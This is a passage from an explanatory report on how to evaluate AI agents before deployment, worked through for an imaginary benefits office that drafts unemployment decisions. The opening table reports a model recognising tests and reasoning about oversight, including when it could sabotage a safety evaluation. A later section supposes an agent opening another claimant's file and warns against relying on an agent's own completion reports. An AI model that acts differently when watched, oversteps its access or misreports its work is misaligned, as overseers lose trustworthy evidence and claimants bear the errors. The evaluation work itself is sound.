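| Copy identifies a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 29.1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the problem with ordinary tests. The copy relied mostly on obvious formatting, such as exam-style questions, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not be thinking about it while it works. The third row is more worrying for staged tests. Results also differed greatly between these tests: the model considered oversight in 96 per cent of its reasoning when it could sabotage a safety evaluation, but in none of it when answering questions on scientific literature. Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem for chat.

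### Agents, rare events and new situations

An agent is harder to replay than a chat because its next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used coding agents.

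To check realism, the researchers showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the model picked the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They used this set-up to forecast how often GPT-5.5 would misbehave as an agent but did not compare the forecasts with its later record, so the method's accuracy for agents is still unknown.

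Most companies don't have millions of conversations to replay. As a substitute, the researchers tried 100,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With this data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A buyer with records of its own customers' requests might do better, since those requests resemble the work the model will do.

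Replaying past conversations mostly misses rare misconduct. OpenAI says that its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, replaying a million gives about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, yet a service with 10 million conversations a day would produce it about once a day. Researchers could replay more of the conversations where failures seem likely and then correct the estimate for that selection, but they would need to know which conversations those are.

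Replaying more old conversations won't help if the situation is new, because they show what users asked of an older model with older tools. A company that lets an agent issue refunds for the first time has no past sessions in which the agent could have issued a false refund, so it has to stage those sessions.

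## Building and validating an evaluation for one AI role

The evaluation of a single job can combine staged sessions, past files and live trials. For example, an imaginary public office handles 50,000 claims for unemployment benefit a year and is considering an AI agent that would read each file, ask for missing facts and draft a decision. Only the figures with a named source are real.

Two American states have tried something similar. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Colorado, where a model drafted questions for staff to send to claimants and employers. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google tool that drafts rulings on appeals.

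### The decision the score has to support

The office first writes down how it will use the score. For example, it could write, "This agent, with this model, prompt and set of tools, may draft decisions on new claims for six months, and an officer will sign each one." Letting the agent decide claims without a signature would need stronger evidence, because nobody would catch an error before it reached the claimant.

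Nevada's contract required 90 per cent of decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. A single rate like this counts a misspelled employer's name the same as a wrongly refused claim, though the refusal does much more harm. The imaginary office therefore requires at least 90 per cent of drafts to be fully correct and fewer than 1 per cent to contain a serious error, which it defines as a refusal or an accusation of fraud that the file plainly doesn't support.

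### From tasks to a test plan

Experienced officers list and rate the tasks as in any job analysis. For an agent, they also write down the worst likely error.

| Task | Per 1,000 claims | Worst likely error | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the weekly amount | 1,000 | Wrong payment, which the office can correct | 300 random files |
| Decide whether the claimant qualifies | 1,000 | An eligible person goes without income | The same 300 files |
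| Ask for missing facts | 400 | A refusal based on half the story | About 120 of the 300, plus staged cases |
| Refer suspected fraud | 20 | A false accusation and a fine | About 6 of the 300, plus 100 past referrals |

Fraud referrals are rare but can do the most damage. Magesh and colleagues cite Michigan, where a system introduced in 2013 falsely accused more than 20,000 claimants of fraud, and some faced fines as high as $100,000. The random sample contains only six fraud cases, too few to judge how well the AI handles them, so the office adds 100 more. It gives these their own pass mark and leaves them out of the overall score, because including them would give fraud far more weight than it has in the real work.

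Testing an agent on past files has two drawbacks. The agent may have trained on them, as the Colorado model did on 46,000 examples built from old claims. The office should therefore set its test files aside before the supplier gets any records, and should prefer the newest files, which are the least likely to have been used in training. The old decisions may also be wrong. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44 per cent of food stamp refusals are incorrect, and an agent marked against decisions like those would lose points for some correct answers. Two experienced officers should decide each test file without seeing the original outcome.

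### Which papers the agent sees

Testers often give an agent only the papers a task needs. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, measured how much this helps. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's records, and two industry experts turned events there into eight tasks. Three agents did each task with all the hundreds of files the employee in that job could see, and also with only the papers one expert had picked, typically nine.

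| | Everything the employee could see | An expert's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Marking points passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Marking points for which the agent read the evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Marking points passed after reading the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |

Once the agents had found the evidence, they did about equally well with all the files and with the folders, so the folders helped mainly by sparing them the search. The folders also raised some agents' scores more than others'. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with all the files but by only 7.7 with the folders.

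Swapping one expert's folder for the other's also changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 points on average, which a buyer could easily mistake for a difference between agents. These figures are rough because they come from only eight tasks at one company, and the overall gain from a folder could be anywhere from 1 to 15.6 points. On one task, the folders lowered the pass rate by 13 points, perhaps because the experts had left out records that the agents needed to interpret the evidence.

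The benefits office can avoid the problem by giving the agent the same access a new officer would have, but to a copy of the case system frozen at the date of the claim. Freezing the copy also keeps the agent from finding the later decision in the file.

### Missing papers, conflicting instructions and unclear authority

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the technical difficulty of a task from its organisational difficulty, which arises when the work depends on other people's knowledge, permission or timing. Its example is working out employees' service dates after a merger. The arithmetic may be trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, and some of the facts conflict.

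They checked 522 prominent benchmarks for six conditions of this kind, and only 23 per cent included even one. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index had none. Benchmarks that limited the agent's authority most often did so through a written policy. In an office, the person who can approve something may also be on leave. Only four benchmarks involved knowledge held by colleagues.

A language model coded the benchmarks from their papers, so it will have missed anything the papers don't describe. Two of the four authors also work for Mercor, which makes its own benchmarks. Even so, the office is unlikely to find a published benchmark that covers this part of the job.

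Barres and colleagues suggest keeping the technical task roughly constant while varying the conditions around it. The office can do this by writing several versions of one claim:

| Version | What the agent finds | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete file | Everything it needs | Draft the decision |
| Missing document | No reply from the employer | Ask for the reply before drafting a refusal |
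| Conflicting instructions | A supervisor's email that contradicts the manual | Point out the conflict and ask which applies |
| Unclear authority | A payment that needs approval from someone who is away | Hold the claim and ask who can approve it |

If the agent handles the complete file correctly but refuses the claim when the employer hasn't replied, it can evidently apply the rules but can't handle missing information. Older models had trouble with such gaps. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared language models with caseworkers and found that the models' decisions were inconsistent when they had no explicit information about risk.

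### Real and simulated claimants

If the agent writes to claimants, the test needs someone to play the claimant, and another AI model is the cheapest choice. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked how well this works by having 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.

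Most simulators were easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people, and it almost never sent a short one. Telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person made some of its habits more human but reduced its overall resemblance to people.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulators overstated an agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest. The understatement may be partly an artefact, because the hardest tasks were those the agent had failed five times out of five with a simulator. An agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time will fail five times in a row about 17 per cent of the time, and will then seem to improve when people replace the simulator, even if its chance of success hasn't changed.

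Their study also shows why it matters who takes part. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. GPT-4o is now old, but any benefits office with a varied public should check for a gap like this.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. The office could eliminate weak agents this way before paying anyone to play a claimant. But it shouldn't let the people playing claimants mark the result. In the τ-bench study, people judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful. The check was probably too strict in some of these cases, but a claimant can also be satisfied with a conversation that leads to the wrong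 payment.

### Marking the record as well as the answer

A draft passes only if the outcome and amount are right, documents in the file support the reasons, and the case system matches the letter. The agent must also have stayed within its authority, so a draft with the right answer still fails if the agent opened another claimant's file to reach it.

Suppose 285 of the 300 drafts (95 per cent) have the right outcome, but 18 of those cite the wrong rule or overlook a document. Only 267 (89 per cent) then pass, and the agent falls short of the limit. Nevada found both faults when it tested its tool on old appeals, though officials say they have since fixed them.

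Two raters mark every draft independently, and a third settles disagreements. Using a second rater shows how consistent the marking is and catches errors the first missed. If each rater misses one serious error in five, one rater finds 80 per cent of them and two find 96 per cent, provided they don't tend to miss the same ones.

### How many cases are enough?

If a claim takes ten steps and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of claims without a mistake. To complete 95 per cent of claims without a mistake, it would need to get each step right 99.5 per cent of the time.

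Errors are rarely independent in practice. The share of claims that are entirely correct could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no two errors fell in the same claim, to 95 per cent, if they all fell in the same difficult claims. Step scores help the office find where errors occur, but it has to mark whole claims to know how many are correct.

Even if the office finds no serious errors, it needs to know how high the true rate could be. If 1 per cent of drafts contained a serious error, the chance of 300 drafts in a row without one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So after 300 independent cases without a serious error, the office can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

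A serious error rate of 1 per cent on 50,000 claims would still affect 500 people a year, which is one reason for an officer to sign each decision. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 cases without a serious error. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300 cases if none has a serious error, and 473 if one does. The office should fix the number of cases in advance, because if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

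Chance affects the other limit too. If the agent gets 270 of 300 drafts right, its true accuracy could be as low as 87 per cent. The office needs at least 279 correct drafts to be 95 per cent confident that true accuracy is at least 90 per cent.

All these figures assume independent cases. Running 30 files ten times each gives 300 results but still only 30 cases, so if there are no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate is about 10 per cent. The four versions of a staged claim count as one case, and 50 claims from the same factory closure count as far fewer than 50.

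### A shadow trial beside the staff

The office has the agent draft decisions on this month's claims, because old files can't show how it handles current ones. The drafts aren't sent, and officers decide the same claims without seeing them. Raters then mark both sets of decisions without knowing which came from the agent.

The claims on which the agent and the officer disagree are the most informative. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 claims, and the raters side with the agent on 60 and the officer on 40. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6 per cent of the time, so even 1,000 claims may not be enough to show which is better. The raters should also mark a sample of the claims on which the two agree, in case both made the same mistake.

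A shadow trial tests the agent alone, but the office plans to have officers work from its drafts. The Colorado trial measured both the model alone and staff working with it. Eight staff wrote follow-up questions on old claims, alternating between weeks with the model and weeks without it. Quality reviewers then compared sets of questions without knowing who or what had written them.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred |
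|---|---|---|
| Model alone or the questions originally sent | 54% | 31% |
| Trial staff without AI or the questions originally sent | 56% | 26% |

Staff working without the model matched its strong result in the first row on the same set of old questions. These staff may have been more skilled than average, had more time, or taken extra care because they were in a trial. The reviewers found no significant difference in quality between staff who had the model and staff who didn't. The model saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance.

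All eight staff nevertheless called the tool useful, so an office that relied on their opinions or on old records would have counted the trial as a success. The model was small and is now well out of date, so a current agent might help much more. The benefits office can find out by randomly choosing which officers get drafts and comparing the two groups over the same weeks.

### Probation and independent records

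An agent can start on probation, as new officials did under the Pendleton Act. For six months it drafts decisions on 200 claims a week from one district. An officer signs each decision, and the agent refers no one for fraud.

The office decides beforehand what would make it stop using the agent. For example, it might stop and investigate after three serious errors in a batch of 300 claims. If the true rate of serious errors is 1 per cent, this rule has about a 58 per cent chance of stopping the agent in any one batch. If the rate is 0.2 per cent, the chance of a false alarm is about 2 per cent per batch, or roughly one in three over the six months.

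The office should get its outcome data from the payment system, the appeals tribunal and random audits, and never rely only on the agent's own report that it finished a claim. State and federal teams already audit a random sample of unemployment decisions each quarter. Appeals alone would miss too many errors, because many people who are wrongly refused don't appeal.

Early reports from the people running a project are no substitute for these records. NASCIO's *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called the first results of Nevada's appeals tool "nothing short of transformational" and said it cut response time by up to 75 per cent. The Nevada Independent later reported that the state had still not begun using the tool, and the head of the agency said that teaching it to make accurate rulings was taking longer than expected. Officials estimated that the tool needs five minutes and human review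 another 10 to 30, while a ruling without AI takes 10 minutes to several hours. The simplest appeals could therefore take longer with the tool than without it.

The office also compares error rates across groups of claimants. Comparing refusal rates alone could mislead, because one group may have more claims that the rules exclude. A random sample of 300 files includes only about 30 from a group that makes up a tenth of claimants. The office needs nearly 700 claims from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 90 per cent accuracy for one and 85 per cent for the other.

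Colorado's researchers stratified their sample by race, ethnicity, gender and language so that each group would be represented. But with only 200 claims, small groups would still have had very few. The benefits office would have to sample small groups at a higher rate and then weight the results to get an overall figure.

### Which decisions still need an officer?

If officers spend 20 minutes checking each of 50,000 drafts a year, the checking takes about 16,700 hours, the work of roughly ten people. The pressure to check less will be strong. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the view in its title to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture.

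*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes deciding which drafts to check by evaluating the agent together with the rule for sending its work to a person. In the paper's example, 16 agent systems audited patients' records, and staff would review the cases in which an agent reported low confidence. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. Reaching a target of 76 per cent required human review of 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. In an office with 50,000 claims a year, GPT-5.4 would therefore need 4,800 more reviews than Sonnet 5, or 1,600 more hours of staff time.

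A target of 76 per cent would be far too low for benefits, and the result depends on an assumption about how often reviewers are right. The method still applies. If the office accepts a share c of drafts without review, a is the accuracy of those drafts, and h is how often reviewers get the rest right, overall accuracy is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Suppose the agent is right 90 per cent of the time, the office reviews the 30 per cent of drafts with the lowest confidence, and reviewers are right 95 per cent of the time. If the agent's confidence is informative, the unreviewed drafts might be 96 per cent accurate, and R is 0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.95, or 95.7 per cent. If its confidence is uninformative, the unreviewed drafts are only 90 per cent accurate and R is 91.5 per cent. An office that requires 95 per cent could use this rule only in the first case, and only if reviewers are right at least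 93 per cent of the time. The office can check the reviewers by including a few drafts with known errors among those they review.

The office should choose the confidence threshold on one set of files, then test it unchanged on another. Chatrath and colleagues insist that anyone who changes the threshold after seeing the results on the second set needs new files to test it on, because the new threshold may suit only the files already seen.

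### When the model, prompt or tools change

The office approved a particular combination of model, prompt and tools, so the approval may no longer hold if any of them changes. Even a small change to a tool can matter. Most of OpenAI's largest forecasting errors for GPT-5.4 came from differences between simulated and real tools.

A quick first check is to run the old and new versions on the same files and read every case where the result changed, because a new fault may not change the overall score. If 15 drafts become right and 15 become wrong, accuracy stays the same, but the 15 new failures might all involve people with two employers.

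The office can reuse those files for quick checks but should keep others sealed for approval decisions. A new model needs the full test on sealed files and another short shadow trial. A new prompt or tool may need testing only on the tasks it affects, unless the quick check finds changes in other tasks. If the law changes, the office should also retest with newly written cases, because the old files are based on the old rule.

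The evaluation won't work if the supplier can replace the model without notice. The contract should require the supplier to give advance warning and to keep the old version available until the office has finished testing the new one.

### Cost, and borrowing evidence from other offices

Good test cases are expensive. Hua and Lian spent about $18,000 on eight tasks, mostly on experts' time. The imaginary office's files are simpler. If two officers each spend 45 minutes deciding a test file from scratch and two raters each spend 30 minutes marking the draft, 300 files take 750 hours. At $50 an hour, that comes to $37,500, about 1.4 per cent of the $2.6 million that Nevada's project is due to cost. A large office can easily afford this, but an office with 2,000 claims a year may not be able to.

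Personnel psychologists have long faced the same problem with small employers, and one answer is validity generalisation. An employer uses pooled results from similar jobs instead of running its own study, on the grounds that much of the variation between studies is chance. Suppose ten benefits offices have tested the same agent, and its accuracy averages 92 per cent, with a standard deviation between offices of 3 points after allowing for chance. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the agent has about a one in four chance of falling below 90 per cent at a new office, so the pooled results justify a trial there but don't replace it.

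The other offices must also have used the same version of the agent on similar claims and marked it in a similar way. Differences in state law alone can make the claims too dissimilar. Colorado's code on labour and employment is nearly 400,000 words long, and an agent that applies it well may misapply Nevada's.

When no other office has the same job, an employer can instead use synthetic validity, a term Charles Lawshe introduced in 1952. The employer breaks the job into parts, finds evidence for each part from other jobs that include it, and combines the results. An agent might have been right 99 per cent of the time when reading pay records at a tax office, 99 per cent when calculating pensions, 95 per cent when applying eligibility rules and 97 per cent when writing letters. If errors are independent, it should get about 90 per cent of claims right. But the estimate leaves out problems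 that arise only when the parts are combined. For example, the agent might misread the reason for a dismissal, wrongly refuse the claim, and then explain the refusal in a clear letter.

A small office can use evidence gathered elsewhere to choose an agent and then test it on, say, 60 of its own files. Even if the office finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 5 per cent, so an officer should keep signing every decision.
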